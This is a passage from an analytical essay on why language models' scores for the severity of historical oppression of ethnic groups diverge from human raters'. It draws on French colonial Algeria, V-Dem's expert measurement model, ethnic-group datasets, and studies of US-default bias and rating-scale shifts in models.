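The definition of level 4 includes colonisation, segregation and legal discrimination, and French rule imposed all three on most Algerians for more than a century. France invaded in 1830. In its *World Directory of Minorities and Indigenous Peoples*, the campaign group Minority Rights Group attributes the disappearance of a third of the population to the invasion and to what it describes as a French policy of extermination. From 1845, areas with a European majority governed themselves, while indigenous communes remained under military rule. The state also took rural land to encourage European settlement.

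The law then ranked people by religion. In 1865 a decree of the French senate recognised Muslims as French subjects without giving them full citizenship. To apply for it, they had to give up their personal status, the separate law that governed matters such as marriage and inheritance. Very few applied. *L'accession des indigènes à la citoyenneté entre assimilation et réformisme* reports two of the explanations people gave at the time: Muslims' refusal to abandon that status, and the attitude of the colonial administration. In 1870 another decree gave French nationality to Algeria's Jews, and being a colonial subject increasingly meant being Muslim.

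The courts defended this arrangement. According to a post on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog about international law, the appeal court in Algiers held in 1862 that Algerians had tacitly agreed not to live under French law, because their defeated ruler had asked the French to preserve his people's religion and property. A set of rules known as the *code de l'indigénat* subjected Muslims to separate penalties and restricted their movement, political meetings and communal life. According to an encyclopedia entry hosted by EPFL, a Swiss university, the code began in Algeria in 1881 and ended between 1944 and 1947. France extended it to Madagascar in 1901, so raters face the same difficulty with that country's majority.

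This history might explain why "Musulemane" got a 4, since "Muslim" was in effect the name of the subordinate legal class. But the same reasoning applies equally to "Arabo-musulman", which got a 1.

### The position of Berber Algerians

"Algérien" also covers Berbers, a large minority who call themselves Imazighen (singular Amazigh) and include Kabyles, Shawiya, Mozabites and Tuareg. According to their 2008 profile in the *World Directory of Minorities and Indigenous Peoples*, Berber speakers make up a little over a quarter of Algeria's population.

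Algeria's Berbers differ from its Arabs mainly in language. Ancestry does not separate the two groups cleanly, since most Algerians have some Berber ancestry and many descend from Berbers who adopted Arabic, according to *Algeria Facts*, an assessment from about 2003 by Minorities at Risk, a research project on disadvantaged groups. The assessment describes French policy as favouring Berbers, although they rebelled in 1871 and fought in large numbers in the war of independence. After independence, the government made Arabic the only official language, and the ruling party kept Berbers out of nearly all its senior posts. In 2001, after a young Berber died in police custody, security forces killed several dozen people in three months of riots. By the time of the assessment, the government had officially recognised Tamazight, the Berber language.

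Complaints continued after that. *State of the World's Minorities and Indigenous Peoples 2009* (2009) records that Mozabites reported exclusion from state jobs and discrimination by the Arab majority. Minority Rights Group (MRG, 2022) called for the release of detained Amazigh activists in a submission to a United Nations review of Algeria's human rights record.

Berbers and Arabs both lived under French colonial rule, though the French gave Berbers some preference. After the French left, Arabic speakers controlled the state. A single score for each group can't show how the Berbers' position relative to Arabs changed.

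### Present position or past treatment

The human raters appear to have scored "algérien" by the group's position in Algerian society today. Chatterjee and colleagues justify the human score of 1 by noting that these labels describe the national majority. The models' explanations for their scores of 4 cited the legacy of colonisation and systemic exclusion, so the models seem to have scored what the group suffered in Algeria's past.

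The raters' reading fits the study's purpose better. A score that puts nearly everyone in Algeria at 4 does little to help a health researcher explain differences between people there. The team also scored people by country of residence to capture their current social context.

The wording of the scale also supports the models' scores. Level 1 is for groups that "have not experienced group systemic oppression or violence", which isn't true of Algerian Muslims under French rule. Level 4 describes its groups as "often" still facing disadvantage, so continuing disadvantage isn't strictly required. The first chain-of-thought question is about historical oppression, and for the Algerian majority the correct answer is yes. The rule on national labels specifies which group a label means, but not which period counts. The raters themselves gave weight to the past in other cases. Chatterjee and colleagues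 attribute the higher scores for Black Americans and Ashkenazi Jews to histories of slavery and antisemitism, together with continuing structural violence.

The choice of reading can reverse the direction of the error. Suppose that the raters had applied one reading to all six Algerian labels. Judged by present position, each would plausibly get a 1, and judged by past treatment, each would get a 4. (This is a simplification, because some of the respondents may be Berber.)

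| Label | Reference score | Reported model score | Signed error | Error if all six were 1 | Error if all six were 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabo-musulman | 1 | 4 | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| magrebin | 1 | 4 | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| algérien | 1 | 4 | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| North African | 4 | 2 | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Nord-africaine | 4 | 2 | −2 | +1 | −2 |
| Musulemane | 4 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Average | | | +0.33 | +1.83 | −1.17 |

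The same model scores are, on average, nearly two levels too high on one reading and more than one level too low on the other. These are some of the worst disagreements in the study, so the averages are not evidence about typical Algerian answers. GPT-4o mini gave the 2s and Gemini gave the 1, so the table doesn't show that any one model contradicted itself. The human scores all come from one team.

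The two readings probably agree for most groups in the study. For example, English people in Australia score low and Black Americans score high whether the question is about the past or the present. The readings differ mainly where a colonised people later became the ruling majority, as in Algeria and Madagascar, the two countries with the lowest correlations. This could explain part of the gap between countries even if the models know as much about these two as about the others. However, the models' errors for Madagascar were mostly of one level, which suggests that the effect was small there.

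### How V-Dem handles disagreement between experts

Political scientists have worked for years on the problem of raters using the same scale differently. Songhori compared model scores with the civil-society index from V-Dem, which tries to recruit at least five experts for every question about a country. According to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026), at least three of the five should normally be nationals or permanent residents, a rule meant to limit Western or Northern bias. The project rejects people with close ties to parties or senior officials. Experts also state how confident they are in each rating.

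The experts work independently, and V-Dem keeps their separate ratings instead of asking them to reach consensus. It then combines the ratings with a statistical model, which Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, set out in detail. The model treats the thing being rated, such as freedom from political killings, as a point $z$ on a continuous line that nobody can observe directly. Expert $r$ perceives this point with some error, whose typical size is $\sigma_r$. The expert also has personal cut-off points on the line, $\tau_{r,1}, \tau_{r,2}$ and so on, at which one category gives way to the next. The probability that the expert chooses category $k$ is

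$$P(y_r = k) = F\left(\frac{\tau_{r,k} - z}{\sigma_r}\right) - F\left(\frac{\tau_{r,k-1} - z}{\sigma_r}\right)$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the errors, usually a bell curve.

In an invented example on the five-level severity scale, a group's true position is 0.6, and two raters both make errors with a typical size of 0.5. The first rater starts giving 4s at 0.5 and the second at 0.8. The first will then give the group a 4 or a 5 about 58 per cent of the time and the second about 34 per cent, although they see the history equally clearly. A plain average treats this difference in strictness as a difference in opinion about the group. Once the model has estimated both cut-offs, it can allow for them.

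To estimate the cut-offs, V-Dem needs different experts to rate the same cases. Five people rate the same years within a country, but overlap between countries is much harder to get because few people know several countries well. Some experts rate a second country over a long period, and others rate several countries for a single year. Since 2016 V-Dem has also used anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary countries that every expert can rate without specialist knowledge. If experts on Algeria consistently rate the same vignette more severely than experts on Sweden, the model can adjust for the difference.

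Pemstein and colleagues illustrate the model's benefit with political killings in the Netherlands from 1900 to 2014. When they averaged the raw ratings, the margins of error were so wide that the Nazi occupation overlapped with every other period, whereas the model put the occupation clearly below the rest. They also acknowledge that the model will miss differences between countries that have few links to the others, because it starts from the experts' average ratings and corrects them only where there are enough shared cases.

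Chatterjee's team could adopt some of this with little effort. Several students could score each label separately before any discussion, and all of them could score a few invented groups. One might be a people whom a foreign power excluded for a century and who now run the state. Their scores would show which reading each student was using.

The statistical model alone would not solve the Algerian problem, however, because it assumes that all raters are judging the same thing. If one student scored a group's present position and another scored its past treatment, the model would treat their disagreement as a difference in strictness or as error, and place the group somewhere in between. Unlike the severity score, which has no date, each V-Dem rating is for a specific country and date. This largely avoids the problem, since Algeria in 1930 and Algeria in 2020 get different scores.

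### Whether other datasets could serve as a reference

Ethnic Power Relations (EPR) is a dataset on ethnic groups' access to central government, and its design makes it an obvious candidate for checking the students' scores. *Integrating Data on Ethnicity, Geography and Conflict* describes the 2014 version, which covers 819 groups from 1946 to 2013. EPR classifies each group in each year as ruling alone, sharing power or excluded. It divides excluded groups into those that merely lack influence ("powerless"), those the state actively targets ("discriminated") and those that have declared their territory independent. Regional experts and research assistants proposed the codings, and a committee and regional workshops checked them against common rules.

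EPR could show whether a model correctly ranks Arab and Berber Algerians after independence. But it begins 116 years after the French invasion, and it measures political power, not schooling, housing or most of daily life. It also includes only groups that some organisation claims to represent in national politics or that the state discriminates against politically. No EPR entry matches a respondent who writes "North African".

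Minorities at Risk, the source of the Berber assessment, records discrimination, grievances, protest and rebellion, so it is closer to the subject of the severity score. Its original version leaves out majority groups, so it has no figure to compare with the 1 for "algérien". A successor, All Minorities at Risk, expanded the list from 282 groups to 1,202. Its scale for political discrimination runs from 0 to 4. Levels 1 and 2 cover neglect, with or without policies to remedy it, and levels 3 and 4 cover exclusion by society or by a repressive state. Neglect and exclusion therefore get different ratings, while the severity scale can give them the same score. The ratings cover only 1980 to 2006.

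The established measures also disagree with one another. In *Ethnic dominance and exclusion*, Vaccaro (2022) compared their country-level averages for 1980 to 2006. V-Dem's exclusion index correlated at 0.48 with EPR's measure. The All Minorities at Risk discrimination score correlated at 0.24 with V-Dem's index and 0.29 with EPR's measure.

Some of this is expected because the measures capture different things. EPR's figure is the share of the population in excluded groups, while Vaccaro's figure for All Minorities at Risk is the score of the worst-treated group. A country that persecutes one tiny minority will score well on the first and very badly on the second. Marquardt (2021), in *Measuring politically-relevant identity, with and without groups*, found a strong correlation between V-Dem and EPR data on political inclusion, probably because those items were closer in meaning. Gemini's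 correlation of 0.852 with the students is higher than any of Vaccaro's three figures, but Gemini and the students applied the same written definitions.

Marquardt also points out that any list of groups may be based on the wrong aspect of identity. In a hypothetical country with two ethnic groups of equal size, only one is represented in government, but access to jobs and services depends on religion. A dataset organised by ethnicity would count the represented group as included, even though its religious minority gets nothing, and would count members of the favoured religion in the other group as excluded. A reference score for "Musulemane" raises the same question of which aspect of a person's identity has determined their treatment.

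The datasets would be most useful as a partial check, because no existing dataset could replace the students' scores for all 334 answers. Researchers could take the labels that match a group listed in a dataset, compare the students' ranking of those groups with the dataset's, and investigate any pairs ranked in opposite orders.

### Bias among expert raters

Specialists can still give biased scores. Little and Meng argued in 2024 that experts who are pessimistic about democracy worldwide mark down the countries they rate. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) tested this on 334 V-Dem experts in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*. Of these experts, 88 per cent believed that global democracy had declined over the past decade.

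A randomly chosen half of the experts answered a question about global democracy before rating the trend in their own country, and the rest answered in the opposite order. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means improvement, the first group rated their country's trend at 0.31 and the second at 0.35, a difference that was not statistically significant. Thinking about global democracy did make the experts rate the trend in local restaurants lower, at 0.63 instead of 0.71.

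Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep the two subjects apart when they judge what they know. The result is reassuring but not decisive, because only about a fifth of V-Dem's experts took part and the 95 per cent interval for the democracy question runs from a drop of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, so an effect as large as the one for restaurants remains possible. The experts' actual country ratings also support the conclusion, since they were more closely related to the experts' views of local trends than to their views of global ones.

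That evidence concerns specialists judging their own countries, whereas Chatterjee's students judged ten countries from written sources. According to Pemstein and colleagues, V-Dem has found that outside experts who rate an additional country for one year can see it very differently from experts who rate it over a long period. V-Dem now uses these one-year ratings to compare how experts use the scale, but not to determine the country's score directly. The students may have judged Algeria well, but the study has no second set of raters with local knowledge to confirm it.

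### What a disputed reference can still reveal

A model may be clearly wrong even when the human score is debatable. Inventing a historical event, which Chatterjee and colleagues list among the causes of error, is a mistake on any reading of the scale, and so is scoring the wrong group. Gemini gave "Indian" in the United States a 5 and cited the history of Native Americans, while the human rater had assumed Indian ancestry and given a 2. The choice between past and present cannot explain that gap. Comparison with the human score drew attention to the case, and Gemini's explanation showed why the scores differed.

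The reply is convincing for errors of this kind but defends the Algerian results less well. Four of the six model scores are correct under one of the two readings. Only the 2s for "North African" and "Nord-africaine" are wrong under both, and under one reading they are off by only one level.

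## How a model decides which group a label means

"Indian" has two common meanings in the United States. The word has long referred to Native Americans, and the census form still has a box for "American Indian or Alaska Native". Immigrants from India and their descendants also call themselves Indian. A model given only "Indian" and "United States" has to pick one of these groups before it can retrieve any history.

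Gemini 1.5 Pro, working through the chain-of-thought questions, took the label to mean Native Americans and gave a 5, whereas the human raters had assumed Indian ancestry and given a 2. Chatterjee and colleagues accept the model's reasoning as valid for the group it had in mind. After Gemini chose the wrong group, its step-by-step reasoning only strengthened the case for a 5. The raters were also making an assumption, since a Native American respondent could have typed the same word.

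The models gave "White" in Palestine a 4, while the raters gave it a 1. The models' explanations focused on colonisation and legal discrimination, which describe the situation of Palestinians. Chatterjee and colleagues consider white people there privileged, and conclude that the models confused their position with that of Palestinians. But US federal statistics long counted people of Middle Eastern origin as white, and a Palestinian respondent might also identify as white, in which case the models would have picked the right history for that person.

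GPT-3.5 Turbo gave two other labels, "Cornish/Irish" in Australia and "Blanca" in Brazil, histories of systemic exclusion that the raters did not apply. "Blanca" is the feminine form of "white" in Spanish. A Brazilian writing in Portuguese would have put "branca", so the model may have inferred that the respondent was a Spanish-speaking immigrant. It may also have applied Brazil's history of slavery and racism to a white woman.

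| Label and country | History the model applied | Model's score and reference score | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Indian", United States | That of Native Americans | 5 against 2 | Wrong group |
| "White", Palestine | That of Palestinians | 4 against 1 | Country's history applied to every group |
| "Cornish/Irish", Australia | Systemic exclusion | Too high | Group's worldwide reputation applied locally |
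| "Blanca", Brazil | Systemic exclusion | Too high | Unclear |

### Three faults that look alike in the scores

Chatterjee and colleagues put all these cases under one heading, misunderstanding the response or its relation to the country. Their other two headings are giving too much or too little weight to particular instances of oppression, and inventing facts. The first heading covers three faults worth separating, because each needs a different correction.

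A model that matches a label to the wrong group may still have accurate information about that group's history and score it correctly, as Gemini arguably did with Native Americans. More information about American history would not have changed its answer.

A model can also apply a country's history to every group in it. It has plenty of information about Palestine, for example, but doesn't distinguish the people labelled "White" from the people the country is known for. This error will mostly affect countries whose best-known history is one of oppression, and it will raise the scores of their privileged groups.

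The third fault is applying a group's worldwide reputation in a country where its position is different. British rule and the famine of the 1840s dominate what most people know about Irish history, but they happened in Ireland. Irish Catholics did meet hostility in colonial Australia, so a score slightly above the minimum would be defensible there, but a score that indicates a history of systemic exclusion would be much harder to defend.

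Changing one part of the prompt at a time would show which fault caused a score. If "Indian American" gets a 2 where "Indian" got a 5, the model scored the wrong group. If every label gets a 4 in Palestine, including labels for foreigners, the model is scoring the country. If "Irish" gets the same score in Ireland, Australia and Argentina, the model is scoring the group's reputation. Chatterjee and colleagues don't report these comparisons, so the faults in the table are inferences from the models' explanations.

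It is also unclear how common these mistakes were. Chatterjee and colleagues write that "White" in Palestine and three Algerian labels ("Arabo-musulman", "magrebin" and "algérien") consistently got a 4 instead of a 1. That can't be true of Gemini, which made this mistake at most once in 12 chances (four labels under three prompts). Only two of its scores over the three runs were three levels too high, and one of those was for "Indian". GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 14 scores that were three levels too high, so it could have made the mistake all 12 times. GPT-4o mini's error totals show that it made the mistake at most nine times. The examples are therefore mainly evidence about OpenAI's two models, and probably about GPT-3.5 Turbo in particular.

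### Which scoring rules help

None of the six scoring rules covers cases where two groups share a name. The rule on national labels comes closest, since it would make "Indian" refer to people from India. But this only works if the model already takes "Indian" as a nationality, which is the question the rule would need to settle.

The rules can either reduce or worsen the worldwide-reputation fault. One rule requires the model to judge a group by its history inside the named country, which is the right way to score "Cornish/Irish" in Australia. But because the rules have no order of priority, a model that associates the Irish with oppression could follow the rule on mixed ancestry instead and raise the score.

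The rule about the named country may be less useful for "White" in Palestine. Its examples warn against bringing in assumptions from abroad, but here the model took the country into account and overlooked the group. The rules on missing evidence and on the threshold for a 4 are more relevant, but a model would have to apply both to white residents specifically, which no rule states explicitly.

"Algérien" should have been easy to score, since the rule on national labels points to a score at or near 1. It could still get a 4 partly because the plain and chain-of-thought prompts don't contain that rule. The error counts suggest that the rule, or the set of rules as a whole, helped. With the rules, the entire sample had seven scores that were three levels too high. There would have been at least 12 if all three models had still given a 4 to the three Algerian labels and to "White" in Palestine.

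A model could also follow the rule and still give a 4 by scoring how the majority was treated under French colonial rule instead of its position today. In that case the model had the right group, and "algérien" shouldn't be counted as a misread label.

### The United States as the default country

When a prompt leaves something open, a model fills the gap with whatever its training has made most likely. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, looked for that default inside three open models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 27B. They built 9,261 everyday situations from published profiles of social norms in 75 countries. In one, a guest hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to advise the host on what to do with it. (In Indonesia, the documented norm is to open it later.)

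Each model received every situation with and without a sentence naming the country. The researchers recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the point just before the answer begins. They then measured how far naming the country moved that state, relative to its original length:

$$\sigma = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{country}} - h_{\text{none}} \rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{none}} \rVert}$$

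Here $h_{\text{country}}$ is the state with the country named and $h_{\text{none}}$ is the state without it. If a model's default is already close to a given country, naming that country should change the state very little. Of the 75 countries, the United States had the smallest average shift in all three models, including the Chinese one.

Arif and colleagues also checked whether the shift had anything to do with behaviour. For each country, they calculated how much more often the model's advice matched the documented norm once the prompt named the country. Countries with larger shifts gained more:

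| Model | US shift as a share of the average for 70 non-Anglophone countries | Correlation between shift and gain, 75 countries (95% interval) | Same, without five Anglophone countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 0.56 (0.35 to 0.71) | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.54 | 0.49 (0.29 to 0.65) | 0.40 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.73 | 0.65 (0.47 to 0.78) | 0.59 |

These are rank correlations, and they don't show that the shift causes the gain. In Gemma, the correlation is negative at some of the earlier layers, which the researchers can't explain. The advice itself is more direct evidence. With no country in the prompt, it matched the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. Naming the country cut this gap to between 7 and 9 points.

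All the prompts were in English, so the default might simply come from the language. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking 32 models questions such as "What is the legal drinking age?" in 12 languages, without naming a place. In the 11 languages other than English, the models gave the American answer in 50 per cent of responses. Models that favoured no country would have given it in 26 per cent, because some other countries share that answer.

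Much of the excess came from models that gave a correct local answer and added the American one, but in 6.5 per cent of responses the American answer replaced the local one entirely. A model that returns a single severity score can't give both answers. Open models also leaned more towards American answers after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests.

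The training text may be one source of the default. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compares American and British word forms in six collections of pretraining text and 21 post-training datasets. American forms were in the majority in every one and made up 76 per cent of the 28.9 million matches in the post-training data. Because the comparison covers only spelling and vocabulary, it is only indirect evidence about ideas of race.

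### Whether models import American racial categories

A model that assumes a US context might also read "white", "Black", "Asian" or "Hispanic" in their American senses, even when the respondent lives elsewhere. Nobody has tested whether this happens when models score severity.

The severity prompt always names the country. In the experiments of Arif and colleagues, naming the country removed most of the default, but it may not remove all of it. When Mor-Lan and colleagues named the country in their questions, the American answer made up a larger share of the mistakes of more accurate models. Among models with more than 70 per cent accuracy, the correlation between accuracy and that share was 0.64.

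The other reason is that American readings of the labels don't explain most of the known errors. A model that applied the American meaning of "White" in Palestine would have given it a 1, as the raters did. Cornish and Irish people count as white in the United States today, so an American reading would have lowered that score as well. The error with "Indian" occurred in the United States itself. Only the error with "Blanca" fits an American reading reasonably well, if GPT-3.5 Turbo treated a Spanish word as a sign that the respondent was Hispanic.

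Researchers could easily test whether a model applies American categories to other countries by having it score each label with its real country, with no country, and with "United States" in place of the real one. If it does, the scores without a country should resemble the American ones, and its mistakes for other countries should lean towards the score the same label gets with "United States".

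Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, provide some evidence of how models represent these categories internally. They trained simple classifiers to recognise from a model's internal state which racial or ethnic group a text was about, then found the words in the model's vocabulary closest to the pattern for each group. "Indians" was among the top words for Native Americans in both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama also had a separate unit associated with "Indian", "India", "Bollywood" and "Mumbai". It therefore represented both meanings, and which one applied depended on the surrounding words.

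The classifiers learned from toxic statements about minorities, which may have strengthened the link between "Indians" and Native Americans. The units that Hu and colleagues matched to Native Americans also responded only weakly or inconsistently to text about them. So the finding shows that the ambiguity exists inside these models, but not how they resolve it when asked to judge severity.

Another of their experiments is closer to the scoring task. The models had to infer a patient's race from a sentence in a clinical note that mentioned only a language or country, choosing from White, Black or African American, and Asian. Llama classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Russian was the most common language among the White patients, so the model may have had trouble fitting Russian speakers into American racial categories. Qwen 2.5 7B made 36 errors in total and Mistral made 21, so one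 model's errors poorly predict another's.

### Whether the language of the label matters

The survey answers came in several languages, but the scoring prompt was always in English. GPT-4o mini gave a 2 to both "North African" and its French equivalent, "Nord-africaine", so the label's language made no difference in that case.

French could still matter for other labels. In France, "maghrébin" usually refers to immigrants from north-west Africa and their descendants, a minority that faces well-documented discrimination. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models answering in French favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A model that linked "magrebin" to France might give it a 4 even in Algeria. This is a guess, and the 2 for "Nord-africaine" counts against it, at least for GPT-4o mini.

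When a prompt names no country, its language strongly affects which country a model assumes. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts about laws and public services, in English and Chinese. When the models had to give a single answer, 74.5 per cent of the responses to English prompts assumed American rules, and 53.3 per cent of those to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese ones.

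Demanding a single answer also raised the share of responses in which the models developed in the United States chose one country, from 37 per cent without any added instruction to 76 per cent. The other responses often compared countries or stayed general. The severity prompt also demands one answer, so a model has to use one meaning of the respondent's "Indian" when it might otherwise have produced a clarifying question.

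The writing system can also matter. In *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI*, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2026) had GPT-4o mini, one of the models in the severity study, predict people's scores in a mathematics competition from their names alone. With a Thai prompt, Chinese names ranked first of nine ethnic groups when written in Latin letters and sixth when written in Thai script. DeepSeek-V3's rankings hardly changed between scripts. Guessing mathematical ability is very different from judging history, but the result is a reason to check survey answers in Arabic, Hindi or Mandarin separately from those in Latin letters.

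Newer models can often recognise local groups when the question calls for them. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tests Gemini 3.0 Flash on Lebanese voters from the seven largest religious sects. The model identified the right sect for 66.5 per cent of them, compared with about 14 per cent for random guessing. It did best on Armenian Orthodox voters (97.2 per cent), whose names are distinctive, and worst on Greek Catholics (34.2 per cent), whose names overlap with those of other sects. For six other countries, the prompt included a list of the relevant ethnic categories.

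A severity prompt could include such a list, which might keep a model from giving "magrebin" in Algeria the meaning it has in France. The list would not settle what "Indian" means in the United States, because a good list would include both Native Americans and people of Indian descent, and only the respondent can say which group they meant.

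## Why a model's scores sit too high or too low

A language model can identify the right group and recall the right facts but still misjudge severity, because it also has to choose a score. Suppose a state barred a minority from its civil service until 1960 but let its members vote and attend the same schools as everyone else. Two raters who agree on these facts can still choose different scores. One gives a 4 because the exclusion was long and official, and the other gives a 3 because the group kept access to most of public life. If a model's threshold for a 4 is lower than the human raters' threshold, it will overestimate severity for many groups even when its facts are correct.

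The best evidence on level shifts like this comes from research on democracy, where V-Dem's expert scores allow a comparison across almost every country.

### Opposite leanings on the same questions

In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B rate 171 countries on 53 V-Dem indicators for 2023. Each prompt contained V-Dem's own question (for example, whether the media are biased against opposition parties), the description of each answer level and the name of a country. V-Dem released the expert scores after both models' training data cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised them.

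GPT-4o gave lower scores than the experts in about 80 per cent of countries, and its scores averaged 0.28 of a level too low across all countries. Llama gave higher scores than the experts in 97 per cent of countries, and its scores averaged 0.5 of a level too high.

Higher numbers on V-Dem's scales mean a more democratic country, so GPT-4o's low scores were too pessimistic and Llama's high scores too optimistic. On the severity scale, the same pessimism would appear as overestimation and the same optimism as underestimation. Since the two models erred in opposite directions on identical questions, overestimation can't be a general rule for language models. The severity study also fits this, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's large errors were mostly too high, while GPT-4o mini's were more evenly split between too high and too low.

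Mistakes by the experts could not have produced this result. If the experts had understated the severity of discrimination in a country, both models' scores for that country would have looked too severe.

When Weidmann and colleagues averaged the two models' scores, the gap to the experts shrank to about 0.1, because the midpoint between −0.28 and +0.5 is +0.11. Averaging helped because the models happened to err in opposite directions, and a researcher would have to know that before relying on averaging.

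### The same questions put to newer models

In October 2026, Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated the exercise in *JEV versus LLMs* with three newer models: OpenAI's low-cost GPT-6 Luna, Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-27B, and JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They also recalculated the results for the two older models.

| Model | Average difference from experts, in levels | Average correlation | Exact matches | Within one level |
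|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.50 | 0.50 | 46% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | −0.09 | 0.63 | 52% | 91% |
| JEV | −0.16 | 0.68 | 54% | 92% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.17 | 0.59 | 51% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | −0.28 | 0.63 | 49% | 90% |

The correlations compare the 53 indicators within a country, so they measure how well a model distinguishes the country's strong institutions from its weak ones. GPT-6 Luna only matched GPT-4o on this measure, but its level shift was about a third as large. A shift measured on one model is therefore weak evidence of the shift in its successor, even when both come from the same company.

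Four of the five models scored too low, and averaging those four would still leave scores about 0.18 of a level too low. Averaging GPT-4o with Llama did bring scores closer to the correct level overall, but it raised the correlation only from 0.63 to 0.64.

The newer models may show smaller shifts partly because they memorized the expert scores. Denney and DiGiuseppe point out that all three were trained after V-Dem released those scores, which could have been in their training data.

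Their results do rule out one technical explanation, that the scores are too low because a model has to give a single whole number and tends to choose the lower one when, say, a 2 and a 3 are both likely. JEV and Qwen also supplied probabilities for the different levels, which Denney and DiGiuseppe used to calculate a weighted average. This improved the correlation for both models (from 0.68 to 0.75 for JEV and from 0.59 to 0.67 for Qwen), but the scores remained just as low because the probabilities already favored the lower levels.

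### Why the shifts were larger in some countries

GPT-4o's and Llama's scores almost matched the experts' for countries where the experts agreed with one another. Where the experts disagreed, GPT-4o's scores were further below theirs and Llama's were further above. In an earlier version of the paper, Weidmann and colleagues show that experts disagree more about poorer and less democratic countries. The standard deviation of the experts' ratings was around 0.25 for Switzerland and Denmark, and around 1.25 for Rwanda and Libya.

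Weidmann and colleagues consider this consistent with models having less information about non-Western regions. A model with too little information might fall back on a general leaning.

But the same pattern could arise without any difference in knowledge, if the models use different cut-off points between levels. For example, a strict rater might give the top score from 2.0 upwards on some underlying scale and a lenient one from 1.5, with both perceiving countries with a typical error of 0.5. For a country at 3.0, the strict rater would give the top score 98 per cent of the time and the lenient one 99.9 per cent, so their difference in strictness would hardly show. For a country at 1.75, the figures would be 31 and 69 per cent. Experts with different cut-offs would also disagree most about countries near those cut-offs.

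One small piece of evidence favours the cut-offs over a lack of information as the explanation. For El Salvador and Niger, where the models did poorly, Weidmann and colleagues compared four indicators that are easy to observe, such as whether the state bans parties, with four that are hard to observe. A lack of information should cause larger errors on the hard ones. Instead, Llama's scores for El Salvador were too optimistic on both kinds, and GPT-4o's scores for Niger were too pessimistic on both. The comparison covers only two countries and eight indicators, which the researchers sorted by their own judgement.

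The two explanations imply different patterns in severity scores, but nobody has checked which pattern occurs. If cut-offs are the cause, scores should shift little for groups at the very top or bottom of the scale and more for groups in between, in every country. If missing information is the cause, scores for groups with the same reference score should shift more in countries that the training text covers poorly.

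### Text that mostly records persecution

One possible reason a model's scores are too high or too low is that people write about some kinds of events more than others. Newspapers, courts and human rights organisations produce documents when someone is attacked, expelled or excluded, but they produce far fewer about a minority family that enrolled its children in school without difficulty.

The distortion could be large. Imagine that a group meets discrimination in 20 per cent of its dealings with the state, and that a discriminatory episode is six times as likely to end up in writing as an uneventful one. The share of discriminatory episodes in the text is then

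$$\frac{0.2 \times 6}{0.2 \times 6 + 0.8 \times 1} = 0.6$$

If a model were trained only on this text, 60 per cent of the recorded episodes in its training data would involve discrimination. This figure is invented, and no study has tested the idea on severity scores.

The closest evidence comes from psychiatry. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four models, including GPT-4o mini, fill in a standard depression questionnaire for 120 kinds of people, defined by race, gender identity, income and relationship status. The prompt told the models to answer according to how likely the symptoms were in each group. On the questionnaire's scale of 0 to 24, American adults averaged about 3 in a national health survey, while the simulated people averaged about 7. Every group Keough could compare with the survey came out too high, by 2.8 to 5.5 points. Using more recent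 survey data narrowed these gaps by about a point but closed none of them.

Most text about depressive symptoms presumably concerns people who have them. Keough suggests that the models had learned what a depressed respondent looks like without learning how common depression is. A model could similarly have learned what a persecuted group looks like without learning how many groups were mostly left alone. Keough did not test this mechanism, and some of the inflation may instead come from how models use rating scales.

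The democracy ratings also suggest that selective reporting isn't the complete explanation. News about politics probably has the same bias towards repression and scandal, yet Llama's ratings were too optimistic for nearly every country.

### Avoiding the ends of the scale

The simulated patients gave extreme answers less often than real respondents did. Real respondents chose the lowest option for about 75 per cent of the depression questions and the highest for 4 per cent, while the simulated patients chose them for 34 per cent and 1 per cent. Since most people in the population score close to zero, avoiding both ends of the scale raises the average.

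The same habit would raise severity scores if most reference scores are low. If a model pulls every score towards the middle of the scale, its score for a group with reference score $h$ is

$$m = 3 + k(h - 3)$$

where $k$ is a number between 0 and 1, and smaller values mean a stronger pull. The average signed error is then $(1-k)(3-\bar h)$, with $\bar h$ the average reference score. With $k$ at 0.75 and an average reference score of 2.2, the model overestimates by 0.2 of a level. It would do so without any opinion about oppression, and it would underestimate the groups that the human raters placed at 5.

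This explanation is plausible for the severity study because the great majority of its errors were of one level, as they would be if models scored 1s as 2s and 5s as 4s. A table of model scores against reference scores would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't report whether those errors were too high or too low.

A pull towards the middle doesn't explain the democracy ratings. It would have raised the scores of undemocratic countries and lowered those of democratic ones, but GPT-4o rated the less democratic countries too low and Llama rated almost all countries too high. It also doesn't explain part of Keough's results. A uniform pull would inflate scores most for the groups with the lowest real scores, but the largest inflation was for people on low incomes, whose real scores are the highest of the three income groups.

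### Sympathetic answers and post-training

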